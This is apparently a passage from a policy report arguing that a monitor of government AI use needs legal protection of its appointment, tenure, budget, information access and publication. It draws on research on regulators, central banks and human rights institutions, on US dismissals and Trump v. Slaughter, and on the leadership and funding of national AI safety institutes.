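A body that tests companies' models rarely faces this problem. If AISI finds that a model could help someone make a chemical weapon, the company has to explain itself and the minister has a reason to act. The finding may embarrass a minister who has promoted the company, but it seldom implies that the minister did anything wrong.

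### How those in office might respond

The second premise describes how governments work by default, as the reorganisations of AISI and CAISI showed. A monitor of government would be even more exposed than those institutes, because ministers would also hold the records it needs.

The third premise is easier to dispute, because politicians often leave independent bodies alone. Hanretty and Koop suggest several reasons. Politicians may believe that independent agencies make better decisions, think interference is improper, or fear criticism for interfering. They can also blame an agency for unpopular decisions.

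The wish to shift blame is probably the most dependable of these motives, because it serves politicians' own interests, but it would not protect the monitor. A finance minister can blame the central bank for high interest rates, but no minister can blame the monitor for how their own department uses AI. Fear of criticism would still restrain many governments, though less so when the report they want to suppress would draw more criticism than suppressing it.

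Governments that want to remove an agency's head usually avoid an open dismissal. Hanretty and Koop found few clear dismissals among European regulators. Resignations for political reasons were fairly common, but in by far the largest group of cases, the government chose not to reappoint the head.

The head of a monitor who hopes for a second term has reason to avoid displeasing the minister. Michael Gilbert, a law professor, told the Karsh Institute at the University of Virginia, "It's hard to keep someone honest when that someone can fire you." Even without any action by the minister, the head might postpone an awkward study until after an election, or replace a ministry's name with "some departments". People outside the monitor would probably not notice.

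### Evidence from regulators

A study by Hanretty and Koop gives the fourth premise some support. They used the dates in office of 321 heads of 87 regulators to measure actual independence. The scores ran from about −2 to 1.9, and they compared these with an index of legal independence that covered matters such as terms of office, dismissal and reporting to ministers.

A rise of one standard deviation in legal independence, roughly a typical difference between agencies, went with a rise of about 0.2 in actual independence. The estimates imply a rise of about 0.5 for one standard deviation in the rule of law, which is about the difference between Spain and the UK.

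Hanretty and Koop illustrate these effects with Greece's financial markets regulator. To become as independent in practice as its German counterpart, the regulator would need the third-highest legal independence in their sample, and Greece would have to become as law-abiding as Norway. Legislators can change an agency's statute fairly easily but cannot quickly change a country's respect for law.

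The raw correlation between legal and actual independence in this study was only 0.03. The effect appears only after adjusting for other differences between countries, such as the rule of law. A likely explanation is that countries with more political interference also write more protection into their statutes. In the data Gilardi and Maggetti present, Italian regulators have some of the highest scores for legal independence, and German regulators have some of the lowest.

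The result is also somewhat fragile. When Hanretty and Koop counted changes of agency head within nine or twelve months of a change of government, rather than within six, the effect of legal independence narrowly missed the usual thresholds for statistical significance.

Maggetti (2007) reached a more sceptical conclusion in *De facto independence after delegation*. According to Gilardi and Maggetti, the study showed that legal independence is neither necessary nor sufficient for actual independence. It used fuzzy-set analysis, which scores how far each case belongs to a category, such as "legally independent", and looks for combinations of conditions that go with an outcome.

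That finding is compatible with the fourth premise, which only requires protection to improve the odds. The conditions associated with actual independence are more worrying for a British monitor. Older agencies tended to be more independent, as did agencies with strong legal protection in political systems where several actors could block a decision. The monitor would be new, and a British government with a Commons majority usually faces few such actors.

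Independence may also fail to produce the results its supporters expect. LSE's *Delegating political powers to regulatory agencies does not guarantee better policy enforcement* (2015) summarises a study of national competition authorities in which legal independence had no significant effect on foreign investment or inflation. But these are distant outcomes with many other causes. The monitor's immediate output would be its reports, which interference could change directly.

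### Evidence from central banks

Central banks provide a longer record. Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti (1992), in *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes*, studied up to 72 countries (21 industrial and 51 developing) between 1950 and 1989. They scored each central bank's statute on 16 legal variables, which covered the governor's appointment and dismissal, control over monetary policy, the bank's objectives, and limits on its lending to the government. They then combined the scores into an index from 0 to 1.

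They then compared the index with inflation. Governments are often tempted to make central banks lend them money, which tends to push up prices, so low inflation is a rough sign that a bank can refuse.

In industrial countries, inflation tended to be lower where the central bank had more legal independence. A rise from Britain's independence score in the 1980s (0.27) to West Germany's (0.69) would go with inflation an estimated 2.5 percentage points lower. No relationship was found in developing countries. Peru's central bank had a fairly high score of 0.43, but prices there nearly tripled in an average year of the 1980s.

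The statutes gave central banks nearly the same legal independence in both groups of countries, with median scores of 0.33 and 0.34, but governments in developing countries departed from the text much more often. In Argentina, for example, the central bank governor's legal term was four years, but governors traditionally offered to resign whenever the government or even the finance minister changed, and they lasted about one year on average. Among developing countries, the turnover of governors predicted inflation far better than the law did.

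Cukierman and colleagues also found that, in industrial countries, limits on lending to the government accounted for the whole effect, while the rules on the governor, policy and objectives added nothing significant. This is partly because lending leads directly to inflation. A lending limit is also much easier to check than a governor's freedom from pressure. If a statute caps loans at 15% of government revenue, anyone with the accounts can see whether the bank has obeyed.

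Such a correlation cannot show that the law caused low inflation, because countries that dislike inflation might both protect their central banks and keep prices stable. A European Central Bank study therefore compared conditions before and after legal reforms in 155 countries over about 50 years. It found that independence contributed to stable prices, particularly in democracies, according to Cyprus Mail's *ECB warns central bank independence key to price stability* (2026). The largest reforms took about ten years to have their full effect. The European Central Bank has an obvious interest in this conclusion, but the study's design is stronger than a simple comparison between countries.

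Legal reform can also shift political pressure onto appointments. Lambert, Kokas and Michaelides (2025) used biographies, press coverage and expert opinion to judge whether governments had appointed central bank governors for political reasons. Such appointments became more common from the 1980s onwards, particularly after reforms meant to insulate central banks from politics. They were also associated with less independence in practice and worse economic results.

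If a government cannot tell a central bank governor what to do, it has more reason to choose one who already agrees with it. Governments have plenty of opportunity to do so. Political scientists at Michigan State University cite a 2023 study in which the executive alone appointed about 70% of central bank heads.

### Evidence from human rights institutions

National human rights institutions, which exist in nearly 120 countries, are more like the proposed monitor than regulators or central banks are, because they report on how governments treat people. Regulators mostly supervise companies, and central banks manage money.

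Linos and Pegram's *What Works in Human Rights Institutions?* (2017) reports that legal safeguards contribute greatly to the effectiveness of national human rights institutions, even under authoritarian governments. This is more encouraging than the results from central banks in developing countries. International scrutiny may explain some of the difference. A network of human rights institutions reviews its members, and those with its top grade can speak at the UN Human Rights Council. A government that ignores the safeguards risks the embarrassment of having its institution downgraded. No comparable network exists for monitors of government AI power.

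The most useful feature was a mandate to handle complaints, because it helped the institutions win broad public support. The proposed monitor could build similar support by letting people ask it to check an AI system that had refused them a benefit. More people would then have a personal reason to object if a minister tried to close the monitor.

The wording of safeguards also matters. Linos and Pegram (2016) examined 22 safeguards in 107 countries to see how the Paris Principles, an international standard for human rights institutions, had influenced national laws. Although the standard is not binding, both democracies and authoritarian states followed its firm terms closely. Where it was flexible, authoritarian states ignored the task or put less effort into it. Complaint handling, which later proved so useful, is optional in the Paris Principles.

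This fits what Cukierman and colleagues found about lending limits. A precise duty makes a breach obvious. If a statute gives the monitor "appropriate" access to records, departments can argue about what is appropriate, but a requirement to hand over the records within 20 working days leaves them much less to argue about.

### Governments that ignore or repeal the law

Critics of the fourth premise can argue that legal protection fails when a country needs it most, because a government that uses AI to entrench itself is unlikely to respect a statute that protects its monitor.

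Recent events strongly support this objection. *The Global Retreat of the Regulatory State?* (Yesilkagit, Papadopoulos and Coban, 2025) describes how leaders in Hungary, Poland, Brazil and Turkey subordinated or weakened regulators. The usual methods include appointing loyalists and passing laws that return an agency's powers to a ministry. In the US, *Dismantling Independence* (Piper) recounts how President Trump fired board members protected by statute. The Supreme Court later ruled that he could dismiss the leaders of independent agencies.

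Yesilkagit and colleagues argue that many regulators are easy targets because they have no visible group of supporters. They also stress that research on how populist governments treat regulators is still scarce, so nobody knows how often statutes have slowed such governments down.

Even so, the objection applies mainly to extreme cases. Most governments that would like to suppress a report are not trying to end democracy. A minister may be willing to phone a director about a report's timing, but unwilling to break a law or ask Parliament to repeal one. Legal protection is most useful against ministers like this.

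Legal protection can also be of some use against a determined government by forcing it to act openly. If a government has to repeal a statute to silence the monitor, voters, journalists and opposition politicians learn that it had something to hide. They might never hear about a change to an unprotected unit's work programme.

That warning is only valuable if others can respond to it. International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation that supports democracy, concludes that resistance is notoriously difficult once a regime has captured the courts, the media and the electoral rules. Freedom House's *Foundations of Freedom* reports that elected leaders from Mexico to Israel have tried to reduce the independence of courts. The monitor therefore needs legal protection early, while the government is still willing to grant it and judges can still enforce it.

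#### A parliament that cannot bind its successors

Critics can also argue that in Britain no act can guarantee that the monitor will exist in ten years, because Parliament is sovereign and can repeal any act by a simple majority. Parliament could repeal even the ten-year protection of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency.

Repealing a law still takes more effort than an executive decision such as Burnham's transfer of AISI to another department. Ministers have to publish a bill, defend it in both Houses and find time for it in a crowded legislative programme. The House of Lords can delay most bills for about a year.

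A government with a large majority can still pass an unpopular bill to remove a monitor's legal protections if it cares enough. EU legislators needed only five months to change the law after the European Data Protection Supervisor ordered Europol to delete data. The act should at least prevent ministers from amending it by regulation, because they could otherwise remove the protections with very little debate.

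Countries with a written constitution can offer stronger legal protection. Germany's Basic Law guarantees members of the federal audit office the same independence as judges, and amending it requires a two-thirds majority in both chambers.

### Whether protection would cost too much

Some objections accept all four premises but hold that legal protection would make the monitor worse in other ways.

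#### Closeness to government

A body that works closely with ministers often learns more than an outsider. Officials talk more freely to colleagues they trust, and they can frustrate a legal demand for information by sending thousands of irrelevant pages the day before the deadline. Working closely with ministers has clearly helped AISI get the Prime Minister's attention.

A monitor's voluntary access, though, would depend on the people it reports on, and would probably end with the first damaging report. A legal right to documents would let the monitor demand them once officials stopped cooperating, without preventing voluntary cooperation before then. A country can also keep a trusted adviser such as AISI close to ministers and give the monitoring to another body.

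#### Accountability

An unelected body with strong legal protection could become careless or partisan. *The Separation of Powers*, from the American advocacy group Pacific Legal Foundation, rejects the idea that experts can be neutral and argues that nobody can take politics out of policymaking. The Mercatus Center's *The Myth of Central Bank Independence* argues that independence lets central banks use their discretion, often with poor results, and that reformers should focus on accountability and transparency.

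Both objections apply most strongly to bodies that make decisions. A central bank can raise mortgage payments, but the monitor would only publish findings, and elected politicians would decide how to respond.

The monitor's findings would still involve judgment, because reasonable people disagree about when a government's use of AI concentrates power and when it merely makes a department more efficient. A monitor that counted every automated decision as a loss of accountability would be presenting a political judgment as a measurement.

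The monitor should therefore answer to somebody other than the government. Under the definition used in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026), a body is accountable if others can observe what it does and a competent forum can make it justify its conduct and impose consequences. The monitor could publish its data and methods, and its head could answer questions from a parliamentary committee. Outside experts could review its work every few years. A legislature could remove the head for serious misconduct, as long as an unwelcome finding did not count as misconduct.

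#### The speed of AI

AI changes so quickly that a detailed statute might soon be obsolete. If an act written in 2022 had required a monitor to examine "automated decision systems", lawyers might now be arguing whether the term covers an AI agent that drafts a minister's orders.

Legislators can avoid most of this problem by defining the monitor's task in terms of government power and letting the monitor choose its technical methods. British auditors have worked under a statute since 1866, and the move from paper ledgers to databases did not make their basic task obsolete. There would still be disputes about what the monitor may examine, because a department could call a system ordinary software to keep the monitor out. The act could let the monitor decide such cases first and let the department challenge the decision in court.

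### What three international standards require

Audit offices, human rights institutions and fiscal councils all produce findings that governments may dislike. International bodies have written a standard for each, though none of the three is a binding treaty. The International Organization of Supreme Audit Institutions adopted the Mexico Declaration in 2007. Human rights institutions drew up the Paris Principles in 1991, and the UN General Assembly endorsed them in 1993. The OECD published its principles for independent fiscal institutions, such as the UK's Office for Budget Responsibility, in 2014.

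| | Mexico Declaration | Paris Principles | OECD principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Constitution and legislation | Constitution or legislation | Legislation |
| Choice of work | No direction from the executive or legislature on what to audit | May take up any question within its competence | May start its own studies within its mandate |
| Appointment and tenure | Long, fixed terms; appointment and removal by a process independent of the executive | Fixed term set by an official act; members from different parts of society | Selection on merit; length of term and grounds for dismissal set in legislation |
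| Money | No executive control over access to resources; direct appeal to the legislature if they are too small | Enough to have its own staff and premises; no financial control that might affect independence | In proportion to the mandate; preferably a commitment for several years |
| Information | Unrestricted access to the documents it needs | May hear any person and obtain any necessary document | Full and timely access guaranteed in legislation, which must also define any restrictions |
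| Publication | Decides the content and timing of its reports | May address the public directly | Publishes in its own name, with the dates of major reports set in advance |

The standards agree closely, although different professions wrote them for different purposes. They do have gaps, however. The Paris Principles do not list grounds for dismissal, so a government can follow their wording and still remove a troublesome member. The Mexico Declaration lets auditors choose when to publish, which protects them from ministers but also lets a nervous auditor delay a report. The OECD's fixed publication dates are better in this respect because a missing report is easy to notice.

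Agreement among standards does not prove that they work, partly because the professions that wrote them benefit from being independent. A body can also meet every requirement on paper and still be timid. But the studies of human rights institutions and central banks suggest how to turn these general principles into rules that are harder to evade.

### The protections a monitor would need

All three standards presuppose a legal basis, so the monitor would need an act that establishes it and lets it choose what to investigate. Beyond that, the standards point to protections in four areas:

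1. **Appointment and tenure.** The legislature should appoint the head, with some say for the opposition, for a single term longer than the electoral cycle. A single term removes the hope of reappointment. The act should list the grounds for dismissal and require a procedure that the government does not control.
2. **Money.** The legislature should set the budget for several years at a time. Ministers should have no power to redirect it, and the monitor should be able to ask the legislature for more.
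3. **Information.** The monitor should have a right to documents, system logs and contracts, and to test the systems themselves. The act should set deadlines and let a court enforce them.
4. **Publication.** The monitor should have a duty to publish at fixed times without anyone's approval. If some details have to stay secret for reasons of national security, the department under examination should not be the one to decide which.

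These protections depend on one another. A head who cannot be dismissed can still do little without staff, and a right to publish is of limited use if the monitor has no access to records. Lambert and colleagues' results suggest that a government will also turn to whichever form of influence the law leaves open. If the act protected the monitor's budget and reports but let the Prime Minister choose its head, choosing the head would become the easiest way to control the monitor.

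## Appointment, fixed terms and removal

A government can influence the head of a public body through its power to appoint, reappoint and dismiss them. Legislators can limit all three powers.

Shared appointment requires two or more institutions to agree on a candidate, which makes it harder to install a loyalist. For example, the Chancellor chooses the chair of the UK's Office for Budget Responsibility, but the Commons Treasury Committee can refuse consent. Shared appointment can also slow appointments, as the long dispute over the European Data Protection Supervisor showed.

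A fixed term is a period of office set in advance. A term longer than the electoral cycle separates the post from any one government. A British Parliament lasts at most five years, so a head with a ten-year term will serve through at least one general election and almost always two. A four-year term that began just after each American presidential election would instead let every president have a new appointee.

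If the term is also non-renewable, the head has no reason to please whoever decides on reappointments. They may still want to please a future employer, so some laws restrict the jobs a former head can take.

Appointment rules and fixed terms do little to protect an institute's independence without removal protection. If a minister can end a ten-year term at any time and for any reason, the term only limits how long the head can stay. Under good removal protection, the law lists the acceptable reasons for dismissal and gives the decision to someone other than the person seeking it.

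### Who leads the six institutes

No statute guarantees the head of any of the six AI institutes a term in the post, although some heads have the ordinary employment rights of civil servants.

| Institute | Head | Who made the appointment | In post since |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, directors | The UK government | Directors by November 2026 |
| CAISI | Arvind Raman, acting director | The Commerce Department | July 2026 |
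| Japanese institute | Akiko Murakami | The government, through the host agency IPA | February 2024 |
| Canadian institute | An official of the innovation ministry; Catherine Régis and Nicolas Papernot direct the CIFAR research programme | The ministry; CIFAR | 2025 for the CIFAR programme |
| Korean institute | Kim Myung-joo, its first director | The host institute ETRI | November 2024 |
| EU AI Office | Lucilla Sioli, its first head | The European Commission | 2024 |

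AISI's leadership has changed several times in little more than a year. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, the UK's communications intelligence agency, became interim director in September 2025. By November 2026 de Zoete and Burnikell were directors, and they signed the letter to the Prime Minister.

Jade Leung left her posts as AISI's chief technology officer and the Prime Minister's adviser at the end of September 2026. The Cabinet Office attributed this to personal circumstances. She became AISI's vice-chair and security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce, and took a part-time fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover Institution. The announcement gave no term for either government role. Nothing suggests that ministers forced her out, although no law would have prevented them from doing so.

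#### Changes at the head of CAISI

The American centre has been much less stable. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, left in February 2025 after about a year. Four months later, the institute became CAISI. In slides for its advisory committee in March 2026, NIST (2026) introduced CAISI through its chief of staff, Andrew Kane, and named no director.

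In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic. Accounts of what happened next differ. Transformer reports that the White House removed him four days into the job. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that he was still completing the hiring formalities when the department picked somebody else. According to Hansen's *Trump Administration Taps Chris Fall to Lead CAISI*, the Washington Post reported that the White House had only just realised that Burns had worked for Anthropic. Anthropic was then in a legal battle with the administration over military uses of its models.

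Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term, replaced Burns. He resigned in July after three months. A Commerce official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the appointment had always been temporary. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in August that the White House had ousted both Burns and Fall, and asked for the specific reasons. The public evidence of an ouster is much stronger for Burns than for Fall.

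Arvind Raman then became acting director, three weeks after he took office as director of NIST. The Commerce Department told Axios that it expected to name a permanent director within weeks. In November ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that the centre still had no permanent director. By then the department had given the centre a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

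The same report cited two former officials who said the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. A permanent director might have objected, but Raman also has an agency to run, and Lutnick can give the acting role to someone else at any time.

Turnover like this probably also makes it harder to recruit a good director. A leading researcher would have to give up a well-paid job for a post that one of the last two directors held for a few days and the other for three months. The bills to codify CAISI would not solve this, because they leave the Secretary free to dismiss the director.

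### Two auditors with strong protection

The UK's Comptroller and Auditor General and the US Comptroller General both audit government spending and report problems with it. Legislators have given them far more job security than the head of any AI institute has.

| | UK Comptroller and Auditor General | US Comptroller General |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the candidate | The Prime Minister, with the agreement of the chair of the Commons Public Accounts Committee | The President, after a commission of congressional leaders recommends at least three people |
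| Who must approve | The House of Commons | The Senate |
| Term | Ten years | Fifteen years |
| Reappointment | Not allowed | Not allowed |
| Reasons for removal | None listed | Permanent disability, inefficiency, neglect of duty, malfeasance, a felony or immoral conduct |
| How removal works | Both Houses of Parliament ask the monarch to remove the holder | Congress impeaches the holder, or passes a joint resolution after a hearing |

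The British appointment needs support from more than one party, because the chair of the Public Accounts Committee is always an opposition MP. Removal does too in practice, because a government with a Commons majority would also have to win a vote in the House of Lords, where no party has a majority. But the act lists no grounds for removal, so the two Houses could remove an auditor for writing a harsh report.

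American law closes that gap by listing the grounds for removing the Comptroller General. Removal by joint resolution also needs the President's signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers, so neither the President nor a narrow majority in Congress can use it alone. Because the term is fifteen years, a president who serves for eight will normally appoint one Comptroller General or none.

Vacancies are a weak point. After David Walker left early in 2008, the US had no permanent Comptroller General until Gene Dodaro took the post in December 2010. Dodaro's term ended in December 2025, and an acting head followed him too. American law reduces the risk by letting the Comptroller General name the person who will act during a vacancy, so a president cannot put a loyalist in charge by delaying a nomination. The monitor's act should contain a similar rule.

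### The American dismissals of 2025

In 2025 President Trump dismissed several kinds of official whose work resembled the monitor's. They had different legal protections, so their dismissals are a useful test of those protections.

**The labour statistics commissioner.** Erika McEntarfer headed the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which publishes the official employment figures. The Senate confirmed her in January 2024 for a four-year term. On 1 August 2025 the bureau reported weak job growth and lowered its estimates for the two previous months by a total of 258,000 jobs. Trump dismissed her the same day and claimed, without evidence, that the figures were rigged.

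McEntarfer had a fixed term but no removal protection, since the statute gives the commissioner four years "unless sooner removed". The need for Senate consent to appointments restrained the President more. In September, the White House withdrew the nomination of E. J. Antoni, his first choice to succeed her, when it was doubtful that the Senate would confirm him.

Inspectors general investigate waste and misconduct inside federal departments. Most have no fixed term, and the President may dismiss them, but since 2022 the law has required him to give Congress 30 days' notice with detailed reasons for each dismissal. On 24 January 2025, Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general at once by email, without notice or individual reasons.

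Eight of the dismissed inspectors general sued. In September 2025 a federal judge, Ana Reyes, ruled that the dismissals were unlawful but refused to reinstate them, reasoning that the President could send Congress the required notice and dismiss them again 30 days later. The notice requirement could therefore delay a dismissal by a month at most, and the ruling came after eight months. Although the requirement did not deter President Trump, it might still deter a president who dislikes explaining himself to Congress.

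The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board reviews whether counter-terrorism programmes respect people's rights. It advises and reports but cannot give agencies orders, so it is the closest of the three to a monitor of government AI power. Its members have six-year terms, but in January 2025 the White House dismissed the three Democratic members after they refused to resign. That left one member, and the board needs three to take formal decisions.

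The board's statute does not address dismissal. Its first members served at the President's pleasure, but Congress deleted those words in 2007 without listing grounds for removal. Two of the dismissed members sued. In May 2025 a judge found that Congress had meant to protect them and ordered their reinstatement, but an appeals court suspended the order that summer. Clearer wording would have helped their case, although after June 2026 even very clear wording might not be enough.

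### *Trump v. Slaughter*

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces American competition and consumer law. Its five commissioners had seven-year terms, and a president could dismiss them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the two Democratic commissioners. He alleged none of these grounds and told them that their continued service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities.

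One of the two, Rebecca Slaughter, sued. She won in the lower courts, which relied on *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision that had upheld the same clause. On 29 June 2026, six of the nine Supreme Court justices ruled against her in *Trump v. Slaughter* and overruled whatever remained of the 1935 decision.

The majority argues that the President must be able to dismiss at will any official who uses executive power, because the Constitution gives that power to him alone, officials use it on his behalf, and he answers to voters for what they do. In the majority's view, the FTC plainly uses executive power, because it makes binding rules, decides cases against companies and sues in federal court.

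The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the President can probably now remove the members of dozens of commissions with similar powers at will. If Congress made CAISI a regulator and protected its head from such removal, the protection would almost certainly be invalid.

#### What is left for a monitor

The case for protecting a monitor inside the executive branch from removal is weaker than it was, but still arguable. The Supreme Court declined to define the limits of executive power, though it accepted that some offices have no such power. It contrasted the power to sue with powers "of an investigative and informative nature". A monitor that only gathered and published facts would fit that description. It would also have no power over private companies or citizens, whereas the FTC had a great deal.

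This argument has two problems. First, the phrase may not protect an office that sits in a department and examines other departments. The Court took the phrase from a 1976 case, in which it described such powers as an aid to Congress's own lawmaking, and a president could call examining departments part of his own supervision of the government. Second, the Court also said that anyone under the President's "general administrative control" must be removable at will.

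The other problem is how a monitor can make a reluctant ministry hand over its system logs. The obvious way is to sue, but the Court placed the discretionary power to seek a court order at the core of executive authority. If Congress let an executive-branch monitor sue, the monitor would have better access to information, but its head would probably lose protection from dismissal.

A monitor's head who challenged a dismissal might lose the post while the case continued, even with a good legal argument. The Supreme Court let Slaughter's dismissal take effect during her case, so she would have been out of office for most of 15 months even if she had won.

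The Federal Reserve, the American central bank, is a partial exception. On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court ruled five to four that Lisa Cook, one of its governors, could stay in her job while her case continued, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). The Congressional Research Service attributes the exception to the Federal Reserve's "distinct historical tradition", which goes back to the national banks of the early republic. A new body that monitors AI has no such history. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, who dissented in *Slaughter*, asked why only agencies that influence monetary policy should be exempt from the rule.

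The Court did not settle whether Congress may still restrict the removal of lower-ranking officials whom a department's head appoints. Earlier decisions allowed such restrictions for some officials with limited duties. But if the head of a monitoring body held such a post, a Secretary could direct their work, which would defeat most of the purpose of protecting them from removal.

#### What Congress could do instead

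Congress can still require the Senate's consent to an appointment, as the McEntarfer case showed. The Congressional Research Service also suggests rules that make a commission harder for one party to control, such as a minimum number of members for any decision or a supermajority vote.

Quorum rules suit a regulator better than a monitor. A president who dismisses half of a regulatory commission, leaving the rest unable to act, loses the use of its powers. Doing the same to a monitor silences it, as happened to the privacy board, and that may be what he wants. A monitor with several members should therefore need very few of them, or none, to publish what its staff have found.

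The safer solution is to put the monitor in the legislative branch, next to or inside the Government Accountability Office. The reasoning in *Slaughter* concerns officials who use the President's power, and the head of such a monitor should not be one of them. *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) also supports this placement. The Supreme Court held that the Comptroller General could not decide on cuts to federal spending, because an official whom Congress can remove may not exercise executive power. The Comptroller General lost that task but kept the protected term. A monitor that only reports would lose very little under the same limit.

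*Slaughter* interprets the American Constitution and does not affect other countries. The British Parliament could protect the head of a monitor from removal wherever it placed the monitor, and other countries could do the same if their constitutions allow protected regulators.

### When the head deserves to go

A head who is protected from removal may turn out to be incompetent, lazy or too close to an AI company. Supporters of the *Slaughter* decision consider this the main flaw of independent agencies. In *Supreme Court rules for presidential removal power in Trump v. Slaughter*, Caruso (2026) argues that officials who could set policy and punish companies had "no meaningful check on their power". The Supreme Court added that protecting officials from the President often just makes them more subservient to Congress.

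The monitor could not set policy or punish anyone, so it needs less of a check than the FTC did. But a bad head could still do harm by publishing unreliable figures or ignoring the most important systems. A long single term makes a bad appointment more harmful, because the head may stay in office for ten years.

A president who can remove a watchdog for any reason may still keep a weak one. In October 2024 a committee that investigates inspectors general found that Joseph Cuffari, the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, had abused his authority and misled the Senate. He disputed the findings. President Biden could have dismissed him but did not, and Cuffari was one of the few inspectors general whom President Trump kept in January 2025.

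Legal protection from removal does not always keep people in office. Richard Hughes, the chair of the Office for Budget Responsibility, resigned in December 2025, days after the office accidentally released its budget forecast early. Sir John Bourn, the UK's Comptroller and Auditor General, announced his retirement in 2007 after press reports about his spending on travel and restaurants. He had held the post for almost twenty years, and it had no fixed term until Parliament introduced a ten-year limit in 2011. Both men had reputations to lose, so public criticism was enough without formal removal. The law still needs a way to dismiss a head who does not care about criticism.

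The act could allow the monitor's head to be removed for incapacity, serious misconduct or persistent neglect of duty, and state that the content of a report is never a ground. A panel of judges or foreign auditors could establish the facts, and the legislature could then decide by a two-thirds majority. The panel would make it hard to invent a charge. The two-thirds majority would usually require opposition votes, so the governing party could not threaten the head on its own, which answers the Court's point about subservience. The act should keep any suspension during the inquiry short, or the government could sideline the head by making an accusation.

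Closeness to industry calls for different rules. Many of the people who understand frontier models best have worked for the companies that make them, as Burns had. Such a person might favour a former employer or be hostile to its rivals. The monitor's head could disclose past jobs, sell any shares, and leave decisions about a former employer's products to a deputy. A waiting period before returning to an AI company would also help. The British act already restricts the posts a Comptroller and Auditor General can take in the two years after leaving office.

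A term of ten or fifteen years suits an auditor, whose expertise ages slowly, but a technical leader who is excellent in 2027 may be out of date long before 2037. A single term of about seven years would outlast any British Parliament and limit the damage from a poor choice. However, more governments would get to appoint a head, so the opposition's part in the choice would matter more.

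## Ring-fenced budgets

A ring-fenced budget is money reserved for one public body that its host or minister cannot redirect. Without this protection, a minister who cannot dismiss the body's head can still cut its funding and blame government-wide budget pressure. How well a ring-fence protects the body depends mostly on who sets the amount and who can move the money afterwards.

### Five ways to fund a public body

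These are the main arrangements, from the weakest protection against ministers to the strongest:

1. **A share of a ministry's budget.** The legislature votes a total for the ministry, and its managers divide it up. They can take money back halfway through the year, and outsiders may never notice.
2. **A named line.** A budget document gives a separate figure for the body, so a cut is visible. A line in an act binds the ministry, but a line in the ministry's own spending plan does not.
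3. **A multi-year settlement.** The government or the legislature sets the figure for several years, which makes it harder to punish a body for last month's report.
4. **A budget set by a parliamentary commission.** A group of legislators examines the body's request and puts a figure to the vote. Ministers can comment but do not write the proposal.
5. **Income outside the yearly vote.** A permanent law gives the body fees, a levy or a transfer from another public institution. Many central banks pay their own costs from what they earn.

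### What the six institutes receive

AISI has its own budget line and a multi-year funding plan, though neither is legally binding. In October 2025 the science ministry published its research budgets up to 2029/30, which gave AISI £66 million for 2025/26 and £60 million for each of the next four years (DSIT, 2025). The £240 million for those four years was part of £2 billion for the government's AI action plan, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*.

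A plan of this length gives funded bodies more security and helps them plan. *Analysis of DSIT R&D budget allocations* (2025), by the science funding campaign group CaSE, welcomed both benefits. But the ministry called its figures a guide and said it might "deprioritise investment that is not delivering the outcomes expected", and a minister decides which outcomes to expect. The same warning covered the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which was also in the plan, even though ministers are not allowed to dissolve it.

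Nine months later Burnham broke up the ministry that had made the plan. When staff change departments, their budget normally moves with them, but the Cabinet Office did not make the 2025 promises and can set its own priorities. Prime ministers can also move whole funds between departments. In April 2026 Keir Starmer moved the Integrated Security Fund, which pays for national security work, from the Foreign Office to the Cabinet Office. He informed Parliament in a written statement (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

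AISI has gained from this flexibility so far. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for it. If the Treasury spread that sum evenly over the three years from 2027/28, AISI would have £100 million a year. The same Budget also created a potential competitor. Koopman's *Budget 2026* (2026) reported that a new National Agentic Security Unit will get £40 million to detect and respond to AI systems that escape their intended controls. A future minister who found AISI troublesome could move work and money to the newer unit.

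Transformer put CAISI's 2026 funding at about $15 million, roughly a sixth of AISI's. Congress provided $10 million, and the other $5 million was half of a two-year loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund that pays for upgrades to government computer systems. Agencies normally have to repay such loans at least in part, so CAISI could have less than $10 million a year to spend once the loan runs out.

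The Canadian government promised C$50 million over five years. Of this, C$27 million goes to CIFAR, according to Brooks (2024), in *Government of Canada announces Canadian AI Safety Institute*. That leaves C$23 million for the ministry's own office and the National Research Council.

The Japanese, Korean and EU bodies are funded from larger budgets, so their individual funding is harder to determine. The table gives staff numbers for two of them as a rough guide to their size.

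| Institute | Best figure and year | Source | Who could redirect the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | £60 million for 2026/27, plus £120 million announced in October 2026 | DSIT; HM Treasury | Cabinet Office ministers, probably with the Treasury's agreement for the new money |
| CAISI | About $15 million for 2026, including $5 million of a loan | Transformer | The Secretary of Commerce, after notifying Congress; the loan is tied to an approved project |
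| Canadian institute | C$50 million over five years from 2024 | Brooks for the total and CIFAR's share | The minister, except for what the agreement with CIFAR commits |
| Japanese institute | Part of IPA's budget; target of 60 staff in the 2026 financial year | Japanese Cabinet Office's draft plan | IPA's head; ministers when they set IPA's yearly grant |
| Korean institute | Part of ETRI's budget, with optional state support under Article 12 | AI Basic Act | ETRI's president; the science ministry for its own support |
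| EU AI Office | Part of the Commission's budget; more than 125 staff | European Commission | The Commission, within the limits of the EU budget |

CIFAR's C$27 million is the best protected of these sums because a signed agreement covers it. The AI Security Institute has similar funds on a smaller scale, with more than £15 million advertised in research grants. A minister would find it harder to take back a grant that a university is already spending than to cancel next year's round.

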